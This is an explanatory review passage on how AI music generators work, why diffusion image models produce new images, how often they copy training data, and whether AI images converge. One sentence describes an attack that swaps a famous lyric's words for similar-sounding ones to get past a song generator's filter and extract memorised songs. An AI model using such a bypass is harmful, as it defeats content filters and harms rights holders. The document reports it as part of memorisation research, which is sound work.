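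To generate longer pieces, models had to keep track of more of the earlier music. Music Transformer and MuseNet, both from 2019, predict the next note from the notes before it, using attention to weight the earlier notes by relevance. Music Transformer's attention also accounts for how far back each note is, so the model can learn a pattern such as "repeat what happened two bars ago" once and apply it anywhere in a piece. Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans (2026), in *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio*, credit this design with capturing long-range structure.

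### WaveNet and Jukebox

DeepMind's WaveNet (2016) applied the same idea of predicting what comes next to raw sound, one sample at a time. To use more of the preceding sound without an enormous increase in computation, it doubles the gap between inputs at each layer. With gaps of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, ten layers cover 1,024 samples, which is only 0.064 seconds at 16,000 samples a second. WaveNet could produce convincing piano sound, but it was very slow, and adding layers could not realistically extend its range to a whole song.

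OpenAI's Jukebox (2020) first compresses recordings into sequences of codes. An encoder turns each short stretch of sound into a list of numbers, finds the closest match in a learned table of 2,048 such lists, and keeps only the position of that match, a whole number from 1 to 2,048, as the code. A decoder turns the sequence of codes back into sound. Dhariwal and colleagues trained three encoder-decoder pairs, with one code for every 8, 32 or 128 audio samples. The pair with one code per 8 samples gives the best sound, and the pair with one per 128 loses much of the high frequencies.

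A network with 5 billion weights then learned to predict the coarsest codes one by one, given the artist, the genre, the lyrics and how much of the song had gone by. Two smaller networks filled in the finer codes. The team trained the system on 1.2 million songs collected from the web. The lyrics came without timings, which made them hard to match to the sound. The team first spread the letters evenly over each song, which worked surprisingly well except for fast hip-hop. Later, they used software to isolate the voice and align each word.

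Jukebox generated songs with recognisable words in many styles, but one minute of music took about nine hours, one to produce the coarse codes and eight to fill in the rest. The team admitted that "we would never hear choruses or melodies that repeat", since the model predicted each coarse code from only the previous 24 seconds of music.

Jukebox handled unusual combinations unevenly. When the team asked for the country singer Alan Jackson with hip-hop or punk as the genre, the result stayed country. But when the team's own musicians recorded an opening in 5/4 time, which the team thought hip-hop had never used, Jukebox continued the rhythm under a rap, developing a combination the musicians had introduced.

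### One song in numbers

Later systems shortened the sequence much further. Many use a stack of codes for each instant, with each code correcting the error left by the one before. For example, if an instant is described by the single number 7.3 and the first table contains 0, 4 and 8, the closest value is 8, which leaves an error of −0.7. The closest value in a second table of −1, 0 and 1 is −1, which brings the total to 7. A third table of −0.25, 0 and 0.25 adds 0.25, for a total of 7.25. Leaving out the last code makes the sound slightly rougher.

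MusicGen, which Meta released in 2023, uses 50 such stacks a second with four codes in each. Qwen-Music, a 2026 system, plans its songs with 25 single codes a second. For a song of three minutes, or 180 seconds, the totals are:

| Representation | Per second | Three-minute song |
|---|---|---|
| Raw samples, CD quality, one channel | 44,100 | 7,938,000 |
| Jukebox, finest codes | 5,513 | about 992,000 |
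| Jukebox, coarsest codes | 345 | about 62,000 |
| MusicGen | 200 | 36,000 |
| Qwen-Music's plan | 25 | 4,500 |

Jukebox's network could take in 8,192 codes at a time. At 25 codes a second, the same window would hold nearly five and a half minutes of music, so the first chorus would still be among the inputs when the model wrote the last one. Codes this sparse can carry the tune and the words but leave out detail, so another model has to supply most of the sound.

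### Codes, diffusion and plans

Google's MusicLM, from early 2023, split the work in a similar way, with one set of codes for structure and another for acoustic detail. It processed prompts with MuLan, a musical counterpart of CLIP trained on 44 million recordings. MusicGen showed that a single network could do the whole job. It predicts four streams of codes in parallel, each starting one step after the previous one. Each finer code can then depend on the coarser ones for the same instant, and a three-minute song would need about 9,000 steps instead of the 36,000 needed to predict the codes one at a time.

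Stability AI's Stable Audio belongs to the other main family, which applies latent diffusion, the method behind Stable Diffusion, to sound. Each step of noise removal updates the whole excerpt at once, whereas a code model has to finish the first bar before it starts the second. Diffusion is usually faster for full songs but has more trouble with lyrics, because the model has to be given, or work out, when each word falls.

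Many recent song generators combine a language model with a diffusion model. The language model writes a plan, such as a sequence of codes, a melody or an editable score, and the diffusion model turns it into sound. Modrzejewski and colleagues describe a weakness in this arrangement. The diffusion model is trained on accurate plans taken from real songs, so it has not learned to handle the flawed plans that the language model gives it in use. One team addressed this by also training the diffusion model on imperfect plans.

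Qwen-Music writes out the vocal melody first. Its developers trained it on more than five million hours of audio, and in blind tests with experts it matched the best commercial systems. They also used preference training, which adjusts a finished model towards outputs that listeners or automatic judges rate higher, as did the developers of 11 of the 25 song systems from 2025 and 2026 in the tutorial's tables. Preference training helps with faults that are easy to hear but hard to define, such as an unsteady voice, though it can also make the songs less varied.

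Suno and Udio have not disclosed their designs, but they very likely predict codes, use diffusion or do both. Nearly all the documented systems do, and the tutorial's tables contain no basic generative method that was unknown by 2023. Whether either system writes a plan first is a guess. Google has published more, including MusicLM's design and a 2025 report by its Lyria team on generating music fast enough to play live. Its newer Lyria products probably build on that work.

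### What the 2026 versions do

In 2024, users of Suno and Udio made songs by typing a description, and they could add lyrics with section labels in square brackets. Casini, Cros Vila and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Analysis of Text-Conditioned AI-Generated Music*, collected 101,953 of these songs, made between May and October 2024. The typical prompt was about 80 characters, or a dozen words. If a prompt named a real musician, Suno blocked the name and Udio replaced it with general style words.

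According to Suno's *Introducing v6* (2026), the latest version allows much more precise changes. A user can ask for a gospel choir in the chorus only, replace one word of the lyrics, or put the vocals of one song over the drums of another. A user can also start from a photograph, a voice memo or a video. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Suno trained its v6 AI music models with help from Warner* that the record companies Warner and BMG helped Suno train the models.

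Paying users can choose between a main model that Suno calls reliable and precise and a "wild" one that is less predictable and more varied. Suno does not explain what makes them differ, but the choice looks much like the trade-off between predictable and varied results that guidance creates in image generators.

Open systems have also improved a lot since Jukebox. ACE-Step 1.5 makes songs of up to ten minutes in less time than they take to play. YuE2, released in September 2026, writes a score that the user can edit before the model renders it in stereo.

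### Repetition and form

Now that a model's context window can hold a whole song, the harder problem is using repetition well. *Do Language Models Need Music Supervision?* (2026) tested this by having models write notes in set forms built from two contrasting units, A and B. A model trained on examples succeeded on 77% of the AABB pieces but only 33% of the ABAB ones. In 26 of its 43 ABAB attempts, it wrote the same unit four times. Another version, trained with rewards for meeting requirements that a program can check, succeeded on 79% of the ABAB pieces.

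So at least part of the weakness comes from training. But while a program can check that A returns, it can't easily check whether listeners enjoy hearing it again. *BEAT* (2026) comes closest to measuring the balance between new and repeated material, by counting how many beats in a piano piece are new and how many have occurred before. With one common way of writing notes as text, generated pieces had 7 to 11% fewer new beats than real ones. Pieces generated with the paper's own format came close to the real balance, so the way a program writes down music affects how repetitive its music is.

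*The Ghost in the Keys* (2025) gives a more hopeful example, a long piece by the piano model Aria in which sections return as they would in a composed work, but it is a single piece chosen by the people demonstrating the model. There is even less evidence for finished recordings. The standard automatic score, the Fréchet Audio Distance, agrees only weakly with listeners' preferences, and Modrzejewski and colleagues find no agreed way to test full songs with lyrics.

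### Control over single parts

Musicians complain most consistently about a lack of control. In *Workflow-Based Evaluation of Music Generation Systems* (2025), MusicGen produced a drum track when asked for a funky bass line. Participants in *AI-Assisted Music Production* (2025) wanted to set the tempo, key and length of a loop, and one asked to keep a result and change only part of it. Another participant found that the output didn't suit the original idea, stretched it in GarageBand and ended up with "a very new direction of experimental music".

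In *VidTune* (2026), people making video soundtracks with Suno were rarely happy with the first result. The model filled in whatever they hadn't specified, so they added instructions such as "no strings". Only four of the lyric writers interviewed for *CoLyricist* (2026) had tried Suno. They thought it might be useful for background music, but none could fit it into their own creative process because it skips every stage between the idea and the finished track.

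The sound artist Krzysztof Cybulski (2026) argues in *Commercial Generative AI as a Tool* that the easier a tool is to use, the less control it gives, and that prompt-driven generators are so easy to use that they fail as tools for creative expression. The argument rests mainly on Cybulski's experience of building interactive installations and instruments. It fits the systems these musicians used, but Suno's newer editing features count against it, since asking for a different choir in one chorus is both easy and fairly specific.

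Researchers have found other ways to control the music. Some train a small extra network that feeds chords or a drum pattern into MusicGen. DITTO leaves its diffusion model unchanged and uses gradient descent to adjust the starting noise until the music follows a given melody or loudness curve. VQGAN-CLIP steered pictures in a similar way.

Someone who wants to control every detail of a song still has to connect several programs. *ARRANGE* (November 2026) began with a composer who wanted to hear a convincing voice over his own accompaniment. With open tools, he had to pass notes, lyrics, pronunciation and timing from one program to the next without losing any of his choices. A voice sample did not guarantee good singing, and sometimes the fix was to find a key that suited the voice.

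### A narrow range of traditions

Most music generators appear to have been trained mainly on Western commercial music. Developers rarely disclose their training sets, and the documented ones under-represent most of the world's music, according to Modrzejewski and colleagues. Casini and colleagues found that 71% of the lyrics on Udio and 47% on Suno were in English. This partly reflects who was using the two American services, so it is weak evidence about what the models can do.

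The way a program represents music can also exclude some of it. DeepBach's grid has no cell for a slide between two pitches or for the quarter tones of Arabic music. In *AI (r)evolution* (2023), Bindi, Demerlé and colleagues, a group of doctoral researchers in London and Paris, warned that music software commonly adopts Western harmony, metre and instruments, which often fail to describe other traditions. Even attempts to cover more traditions can have this problem. *Exploring LLMs for South Asian Music Understanding and Generation* (2026) had models write Bengali songs in a text notation and estimated how well structured they were by counting the scores that contained a repeat sign. That count can miss songs in which the opening phrase returns with small changes, because they don't need a repeat sign.

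Models that work directly on sound avoid the grid, but Morreale, Martinez-Ramirez and colleagues argue in *Reductive, Exclusionary, Normalising* (2025) that they are still reductive. Rule-based programs could make only what their rules allowed. Learning from recordings was supposed to remove that limit, but the newer systems still cover only part of the range of possible music. They also rest on unexamined assumptions, such as the idea that a text label can capture what a piece of music means.

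No human musician covers all possible music either, and a composer may benefit from working within a style. But a composer can decide to leave that style, as Schoenberg did, while a generator's training set and codes fix its range until somebody retrains it. Morreale and colleagues suggest that these systems may be more useful to artists if developers stop trying to replicate how people make music. The musician with the stretched GarageBand samples had already made something new from a result that didn't suit the task.

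## 2023–2026: Why image generators produce new images, and how new they are

A generator's training set limits what it can make, yet most of its output is not in that set. Diffusion models made this a mathematical puzzle, because their training has a single best solution, and a model that reached it could only return its training images. The physicist Giulio Biroli said in Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Uncover Hidden Ingredients Behind AI Creativity* (2025), "If they worked perfectly, they should just memorize." Researchers therefore looked for the source of new images in the ways real networks fall short of the best solution.

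### What a perfect model would do

In the smallest case, the two training "images" are single numbers, +1 and −1. *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models* (Chen, 2025) uses a version of diffusion that adds noise without shrinking the original, so a noisy value is x = y + σε, where y is +1 or −1, ε is random noise and σ is the noise level.

The best guess of y is the average of +1 and −1, weighted by how probable it is that x came from each. Static of a given size s has a probability proportional to exp(−s²/2σ²). Putting in the distances from x to the two points shows that +1 is exp(2x/σ²) times as likely an origin as −1, and the weighted average comes out as

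x̂ = tanh(x/σ²)

The function tanh rises from −1 to +1 in an S-shaped curve through zero. At σ = 0.3 and x = 0.1, +1 is about nine times as likely as −1, and the best guess, x̂, is 0.80. The score function, (x̂ − x)/σ², gives the direction of the next move. It is positive here, so the sample moves right.

The sampler then mixes its guess with less noise and repeats. At σ = 0.2 the sample is at 0.33 and the best guess already rounds to 1.00. At σ = 0.1 the sample is at 0.67, and when the noise is gone it is at 1. Samples that start to the right of zero end at +1, and those that start to the left end at −1.

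With whole pictures, the best guess is also an average of all the training images, weighted by how probable it is that the noisy picture came from each. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2025) describes a feedback loop. The closer the sample gets to one training image, the more weight that image receives, which pulls the sample closer still. Soon one image has nearly all the weight, so a sampler that follows the exact score function of the training set, which Kamb and Ganguli call the ideal score function, reproduces that image.

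### Smoothing the score function

The ideal guess changes very abruptly when there is little noise. At σ = 0.1, it jumps from −0.76 to +0.76 as x moves from −0.01 to 0.01. Engineers often train networks with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and a network with small weights cannot easily change its output that abruptly.

Chen trained small two-layer networks to fit the ideal score function for the two points and found that they replaced the cliff with a gentler slope. Their output closely matched a simple formula in which the guess is x/(1 − δ) for x between −(1 − δ) and 1 − δ, and still −1 or +1 outside that zone. Here δ lies between 0 and 1, and stronger weight decay makes it smaller, which widens the zone. Chen also proved that, at low noise, a function of this kind is nearly the smoothest one that stays within a small error of the ideal, provided δ shrinks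 in proportion to σ.

Taking δ = 2σ as an illustration, the sample that started at 0.1 now goes somewhere else.

| Noise level σ | Ideal: sample | Ideal: guess | Smoothed: sample | Smoothed: guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1.00 | – | 0.25 | – |

The smoothed version produces 0.25, which was not in the training set. A sample that was above 0.4 when σ was 0.3 would still have ended at +1, so this model would produce both copies and new values.

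Chen's work on higher dimensions explains why a sample that lands between two training images need not be blurry. Suppose the two images are points on a line drawn across a page, and the noise pushes samples off the line as well as along it. Across the line, the ideal score function is already linear, so smoothing doesn't change it, and the samples still fall onto the line and spread out only along it. *Towards demystifying the creativity of diffusion models* (Chen, 2026), Google's post about the work, compares recognisable pictures to a thin sheet, which mathematicians call a data manifold, inside the much larger space of all possible pixel values. A smoothed model can reach the sheet and settle on a part of it where there was no training image. Stopping the exact process early would not have this effect, because it only gives training images with some noise left on them.

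Chen tested this on cases small enough to draw. With four training points on a line, a trained network's samples spread out much as the smoothed formula predicted, instead of collapsing onto the points. With training points spaced evenly around a circle, the samples lay almost on the straight lines between neighbouring points, forming a polygon. This happened even without weight decay, apparently because ordinary gradient descent also favours smooth functions. Samples between the training points fell slightly inside the circle, but this error shrank as Chen added points. In pictures, the equivalent error might look like a faint double exposure.

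The largest of these experiments had 20 dimensions, whereas a picture from Stable Diffusion has hundreds of thousands. Chen calls the setup "vastly simplified" and leaves irregular data and more complex networks to later work.

### Mosaics of training patches

According to Quanta Magazine, the extra fingers in early AI pictures reminded Mason Kamb, a graduate student at Stanford, of how embryos develop, with each cell responding to its neighbours without a plan of the whole body. Kamb and his supervisor, Surya Ganguli, then looked for something similar in convolutional networks.

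Two properties of these networks mattered. The output at each pixel depends only on a patch of the picture around it, which is called locality. And because the network slides the same weights across the whole picture, shifting the input simply shifts the output, which is called translational equivariance. Neither property is compatible with the ideal score function, which compares whole pictures. Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best score function that a network with both limits could have. For pixel i of a noisy picture z, it is

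s(i) = Σₚ wₚ (αp₀ − zᵢ) / σ²

wₚ = exp(−‖z_Ω − αp‖² / 2σ²) / Σ_q exp(−‖z_Ω − αq‖² / 2σ²)

Here p and q run over every patch of a given size in every training image, p₀ is the centre pixel of patch p, and z_Ω is the patch of the noisy picture around pixel i. The double bars mean the sum of squared differences, and α and σ are the amounts of picture and static in the mixture. The formula compares a pixel's surroundings with every patch in the training set, gives the most similar patches the most weight, and moves the pixel towards the weighted average of their centres. Two distant pixels can move towards patches from different images, whereas the ideal score function moves all pixels towards the same training image.

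Kamb and Ganguli's simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and uses patches of three by three pixels. If black is −1 and white is +1, the weighted average in the formula reduces to tanh(αS/σ²), where S is the sum of the nine pixels in the patch. This is the same curve as in the two-point case, but each pixel now depends on its own neighbourhood. The picture turns white where the starting static is a little brighter and black elsewhere.

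In the finished picture, every pixel is pure black or pure white and matches the majority colour of the patch around it. A black stripe two pixels wide meets this condition, since the patch around each of its pixels has six black pixels and three white ones. The condition rules out stripes one pixel wide and the sharp corners of black squares, where the corner pixel's patch has four black pixels and five white ones. The number of patterns that meet the condition grows exponentially with the size of the picture, so two training images are enough to produce a huge variety of new ones.

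Under Chen's mechanism, a network trained on the same two images that saw the whole picture and smoothed its score function would instead produce uniform grey images, in shades between black and white. This mechanism creates new tones, while the other rearranges existing ones, and a real network may well do some of both.

### Predicting individual pictures

In an unusually strict test of their formula, Kamb and Ganguli used it to compute pictures directly from the training images, without running a trained network. Then they gave the same starting noise to trained networks and compared the results picture by picture. The training sets were handwritten digits, items of clothing, small photographs of animals and vehicles, and celebrity faces 32 pixels wide. They did have to choose the patch size, which they measured in the trained networks. The patch size started large and shrank as the noise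 decreased, so the networks settled the overall layout first and the detail last.

The measure of agreement, r², is the share of the variation between pixels that the theory's prediction of each picture accounts for, and 1 is a perfect match. For the best type of network on each training set, the median was between 0.94 and 0.96, and for some others it was as low as 0.89. Luca Ambrogioni, a computer scientist at Radboud University who was not involved in the work, told Quanta Magazine that the theory's strength was making very accurate predictions of "something very nontrivial".

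The formula also often reproduced the mistakes that networks trained on clothing made from the same noise, such as trousers with three legs, tops with three arms and shoes with two toes. In the last stages of the process, the patches were less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture turned into a sleeve without any information about how many sleeves there already were.

Most modern image models also have attention layers, which relate distant parts of a picture to each other and so break the assumption of locality. When Kamb and Ganguli compared the formula with such a network on 100 pictures, the formula's median r² fell to 0.77, while the ideal score function's was only 0.48. In the largest group of pictures, the network seemed to have turned the mosaic into a coherent object by sharpening the foreground and smoothing the background. The theory does not explain how it did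 this.

### Small changes to the network

In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) found that two networks whose pixels depended on patches of the same size did not produce similar pictures, so locality is not the whole explanation. They trained several versions of a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks a picture in stages and then enlarges it again, on the same 1,000 celebrity faces, and started every version from the same noise. With more stages of shrinking, each output pixel depends on a larger part of the picture.

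| Version of the network | Faces it produced |
|---|---|
| Three stages (the usual design) | New and fairly realistic |
| Four stages | Mostly copies of training faces |
| Two stages | Badly distorted |
| Three stages, fewer channels | Blurred |
| Three stages, picture edges joined in a loop | New, but with features placed regardless of position |

The three versions with three stages had patches of the same size and learned from the same faces. Levine and Weiss conclude that neither locality nor the statistics of the training set, which another team had proposed as the main cause, is enough on its own. They argue that diffusion models succeed only when the limits built into the network happen to suit the kind of picture it has to make.

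They also proved results for very simple networks. One that can only multiply and add learns only the average of its training images and how pairs of pixels vary together, so two sets of faces that matched on both would lead to identical outputs. Another simple network, with layers of 1,000 units, copied the 1,000 training faces, while versions with 500 and 100 units made new faces with less detail. Levine and Weiss acknowledge that their proofs cover only simple models, and that 1,000 images are too few for high-quality results.

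Most of the possible designs in their table produced copies or a mess. Realistic new pictures therefore depend partly on engineers having chosen a network that suits photographs, so the engineers may deserve some of the credit for the novelty.

All of this work concerns small models that run without a prompt. Stable Diffusion adds compressed codes, attention and guided text prompts, and no theory yet predicts its individual images. Applying Kamb and Ganguli's formula to it directly would also be impractical, because each step requires comparing every patch with every patch in the training set. In *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory*, Neogi and Iqbal (2026) used methods from physics to find a simpler approximation, but tested it only on toy data and handwritten digits.

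*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the theory to models that work with discrete symbols. One such design, masked diffusion, hides symbols and then fills them in. Locality and equivariance were not enough to determine what a masked diffusion model would generate. Chat models that predict a picture piece by piece are even less like the models the theory first covered. Quanta Magazine notes that language models also seem creative without relying on either property, and Biroli told the magazine that the Stanford work was "not the whole story".

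### Copies in large models

Large models sometimes copy their training images, as the perfect model would. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) searched for such copies in the output of Stable Diffusion, which was trained on 160 million images. The researchers took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training images and generated 500 pictures from each, 175 million in total. Different starting noise normally produces different pictures, so they flagged any caption for which at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical to each other, and compared those pictures with the training set.

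"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" (2023) reported 94 copies of training images from Stable Diffusion that met a strict limit on pixel differences, and 109 when it also counted near-copies identified by eye. The prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", the name of an American evangelist, produced a nearly exact copy of her Wikipedia portrait. Most of the copies (58%) were photographs of a recognisable person, and many of the rest were products, logos or posters.

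That is about one caption in 3,200, even among those most likely to produce copies. But the definition of a copy was narrow, and a new, perfectly recognisable picture of Barack Obama did not count. Another 2023 study, by Somepalli and colleagues, counted pictures that reproduced the content of a training image less exactly. According to *Exploring Musical Roots* (2024), that study found a rate of at least 1.88% for Stable Diffusion. The two studies measured different things, so people who disagree about how much AI "copies" may be using different definitions.

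Duplication was a major cause of the copying. Most of the copied images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set, though the team had deliberately searched among duplicates. When the team tested the 10,000 most unusual images, Stable Diffusion did not reproduce any. Imagen, a larger Google model, copied 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated images and three of its 500 most unusual ones, each of which had appeared only once. The team attributed this to Imagen's size, longer training and smaller training set.

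Small training sets make copying much easier. Nasr and colleagues trained 16 models on halves of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, and generated about a million pictures. Among them were 1,280 different training images, 2.5% of the collection. As a model's pictures improved during training, it became easier to tell which images it had learned from. This is expected in theory, since a model that fits its objective better is closer to the ideal score function.

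Removing duplicates does not completely stop models from copying their training data. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) trained models on 20,000 strings of symbols built from a fixed set of rules, much as a scene consists of objects and objects of parts. Although no string was repeated, the models still copied strings, starting with those made of the most common parts. Before they copied whole strings, they overproduced the common parts, which the team suggests is one source of the blandness people call "slop". More varied data delayed the copying. This result is hard to reconcile with Imagen's three unusual images, but three is a small number, and the team saw the same pattern in models trained on images.

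Earlier research found that particular words in a prompt trigger the copying of training images. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) builds on this by steering the model away from the memorised prompt while it generates the picture, without retraining it. Steering too hard degrades the picture.

### Copies in music

There is less evidence for music because few developers publish measurements, as Modrzejewski and colleagues point out in their tutorial. Memorisation in audio diffusion models also grows as training sets shrink. The developers of MusicGen found both exact and partial copies of training music, according to *Watermarking Training Data of Music Generation Models* (2024).

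*Long-form music generation with latent diffusion* (2024) describes a search for copied music in the output of Stable Audio. The researchers found 5,566 repeated recordings in the training set, which the model was most likely to copy, and used the matching prompts to generate music. They listened to the 50 results closest to the training data and heard no copies. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) describes a similar audit of a system that generates one instrumental part at a time and logs whose music it drew on. The auditors reused the exact settings from training, which should bring out any memorised music, and found only one copied recording whose owners were missing from the log.

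In both audits, developers checked for copies under ordinary use, but someone trying to extract a song can have more success. Modrzejewski and colleagues describe an attack on commercial and open song generators that replaces the words of a famous lyric with similar-sounding ones. The new words get past the filter, but they sound close enough to the originals that the model reproduces the song it has memorised.

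### Removing one artist at a time

A generated picture may copy nothing and still depend heavily on one artist's work. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) tested this by removing works from the training set and generating the same picture again. Retraining a model for every removal would have taken far too long, so they built each generator out of many smaller models, each trained on only part of the data. To remove an image, they switched off the models trained on it.

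MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) studied 24 generators with training sets of between 256 and more than 160,000 images. For each generated picture, the researchers found the largest change that removing any single training image could cause. The larger the training set, the smaller this change was. The pattern also held when they removed all the images by one artist or of one person, and when they trained 1,282 small models from scratch as a check.

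Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources*, by the image-licensing consultant Paul Melcher, describes two of the examples. A generator trained on 1,336 artworks made a picture whose closest match was a fifteenth-century painting attributed to Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Removing Campin's works from the training data changed the picture substantially. In a generator trained on 50,000 artworks, removing everything by the painter Thomas Jones left the picture essentially the same. In the larger generators, removing the training image that looked most like the output would almost never have changed the output.

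Dai and Gifford suspect that large collections repeat the same features many times, so other works can stand in for any that are missing. If so, removing duplicates might reduce copying but also make a picture depend more on individual works. Commercial models learn from around a billion images, so applying the result to them is an extrapolation, though in the direction of the trend. The result also does not cover memorised pictures, which such models still produce about once in a million outputs.

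Gifford told MIT that the models are creative and "not simply copying what they are fed". The experiment is better evidence that they don't simply copy than that they are creative. It removes one artist at a time, and Dai conceded to Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, that without the artworks there would be no model. The fact that an image doesn't depend on any one artist is also weak evidence that it is original. Nobody can trace a cliché to one author either, because so many people have used it.

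### Is "in between" a narrow limit?

Tom May, a journalist who writes about art and design, replied to Google's July 2026 post in Creative Bloq's *Google thinks maths proves its AI is genuinely creative… but is it?* He accepted the mathematics and welcomed it as a correction to the idea that image generators only stitch together stolen fragments, but he objected to the word "creativity". Finding a point between two training images is "geometry, not self-expression", he wrote, whereas van Gogh's skies came from Japanese prints, mental illness and years of experiment with colour and brushwork.

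Chen's post made a more modest claim than that headline. Chen put "creativity" in quotation marks, defined it as the ability to produce new data instead of memorising, and called the work an "initial effort". May was also a little too generous about the fragments. For convolutional networks, Kamb and Ganguli's theory comes close to describing a collage, since each finished pixel is the centre of some training patch. By the end of the process, the patches are only a few pixels wide, so few artists would recognise one.

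Both mechanisms produce what Boden calls combinational creativity, which therefore does not require understanding what is being combined. Whether they allow more than that depends on how much room there is between the training images. On a strict view there is too little, because the output consists of intermediate values or rearranged patches, and neither mechanism favours a picture for breaking the rules of the styles in the training set. A change that Boden would call transformational could then happen only by accident, or because a person noticed something odd and pursued it.

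On a looser view, the images can count as new because so many combinations are possible. If a picture had 100 regions and each could follow any of 1,000 patches, there would be 10³⁰⁰ possible mosaics. People also work from what they have seen, as van Gogh did with Japanese prints. Benjamin Hoover, who studies diffusion models at Georgia Tech and IBM, told Quanta Magazine that human and AI creativity "may not be so different", because both assemble things from experience.

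The number of possible pictures is not a strong argument by itself, since random static also comes in astronomically many versions. It matters more what proportion of the mosaics are worth looking at, and whether any show what people would call a new style. One way to test for new styles would be to train a large model only on art made before a certain year and see whether anyone could get a later style out of it. Chen, Kamb and Ganguli worked with points, digits and thumbnail photographs, which are too simple for such a test.

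## 2024–2026: Do AI images become more alike?

An image generator can make pictures that match nothing in its training set and still give all its users much the same kind of picture. People who complain that AI images all look alike may mean that a model's default output, made with little direction from the user, is narrow. They may also mean that a group of people produces less varied work with the model than without it, or that the model cannot make any other kind of picture. Each claim needs its own evidence, but writers often treat evidence for one as proof of another.

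### A hundred rounds of pictures and captions

The best-known experiment works like the children's game of telephone. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) connected Stable Diffusion XL, an open image generator, to LLaVA, a model that describes images. The generator drew a picture from a prompt, LLaVA described it in at most 50 words, and the generator drew the next picture from that description. Each run lasted 100 rounds without human intervention.

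The team started from 100 one-sentence scenes, which a search program had made as different from each other as it could. They ran each scene at seven settings of LLaVA's temperature, which controls how often the model picks a less likely word, for 700 runs. One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents. The pictures changed to people reading in a library, then to a luxurious red room.

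Most of the change came early, and the size of each step levelled off after about 20 rounds. The runs ended with stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors, city streets at night and a few other stock subjects. Hintze and colleagues sorted the 700 final descriptions into 12 groups and called the result "visual elevator music". A higher temperature made the pictures change more from round to round, but they ended with much the same motifs.

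The count of 12 groups is less reliable than headlines suggest, because it partly reflects the rule of thumb the researchers used to choose the number of groups. The sorting program will divide any collection into groups. The rule gave 12 groups for all 700 descriptions, but between 14 and 20 for the 100 descriptions at each temperature, and the full set cannot contain fewer kinds of scene than a part of it. The recurring images, such as a lonely tree or a room with three tall windows, are harder to attribute to the sorting method.

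The team repeated the experiment with all 16 pairings of four image generators and four describers, running each pairing 40 times. The pictures again ended in clusters of similar images, which varied slightly from pair to pair. The choice of describer accounted for 13.6% of the variation in how far the descriptions moved in each round, and the choice of generator for only 0.2%. So the drift seems to depend more on the describer than on the generator.

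### Why the loops drift

*A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models* (2026) treats this kind of feedback as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. An invented example shows how a weak preference can come to dominate. Suppose that in each round a lighthouse has a 2% chance of turning into something else, and any other picture has a 10% chance of turning into a lighthouse. If no run starts with a lighthouse, 10% will show one after one round, 60% after ten and 77% after twenty. The share settles near 83% whatever the runs started with, but someone who generates only one picture would see a lighthouse just 10% of the time.

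The example also fits the results when Hintze and colleagues ran some loops for 1,000 rounds. The motifs were very stable after the first hundred, but according to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*, a run sometimes switched abruptly to a different generic motif several hundred rounds later. The team examined these long runs only superficially, so nobody knows how common the switches are.

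Hintze attributes the similarity to the training set. The common denominator of millions of pictures, he told Scimex, "is what we take pictures of". The paper suggests that stock photography and tourist pictures may be overrepresented. It also cites the models' architecture as a cause, and the experiment cannot separate the two. The team proposes doing so in future work by comparing models of the same design trained on different data.

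Some of the drift probably comes from the set-up. The generator has to fill in whatever a 50-word caption leaves out, most likely with something typical. The team prompted LLaVA for "vivid, artistic terms", which may account for some of the storms. They also left the generator's guidance at its default of 7.5, which reduces variety in every round.

The models were older open ones, and there is little evidence about newer systems. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026), a similar loop mostly produced successive pictures that resembled each other from the second round, but this does not show that different starting points lead to similar pictures. *SCHEMA for Gemini 3 Pro Image* (2026) reports that when a newer Google model repeatedly edits its own output, the picture is moderately damaged by the second edit and severely damaged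 from the third. That evidence comes from a handful of practitioners' observations, and they saw smudges and stray lines rather than a drift towards lighthouses.

### People drift too

Information passed from person to person also loses detail and becomes more familiar. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett showed this in 1932 with serial reproduction, in which each person retells the previous person's version from memory. A Native American tale about ghosts ended as an ordinary story of a fight and a death. In a 2007 experiment that Hintze and colleagues cite, people learned a mathematical relationship from examples, and their answers became the examples for the next person. Whatever relationship the first person learned, the answers moved towards a straight line sloping upwards.

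These experiments show what people expect, and nobody takes them as proof that people cannot invent a story. The loops likewise show the models' biases. Hintze and colleagues argue that AI loops lose diversity more completely than human chains, but they did not test people on the same prompts. They also cite experiments in which people who could respond to one another kept more variety than people in a one-way chain.

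The loop has no goal and no way to reject a picture, whereas Jason Allen discarded hundreds of Midjourney images before he had his prize-winner. Artbreeder, a website where users remix each other's AI pictures, is closer to how people use these tools. Youngblood, Nusz and Simon (2026), in *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions*, studied 130,882 images from 368 "remix parties" on the site, each of which began with one picture and branched out as people built on it.

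Pictures converged there too, but more weakly. The average distance between a picture and the ones it came from fell from 0.45 at the first remix to 0.30 after thirteen or more. The share of close-up portraits of women rose by about three percentage points, while the share of landscapes and architecture fell by about five. Youngblood and colleagues found no clear evidence of fixed end points like the lighthouses, and they could not tell whether the users' taste or the models caused the drift. More unusual pictures got more likes but not more remixes.

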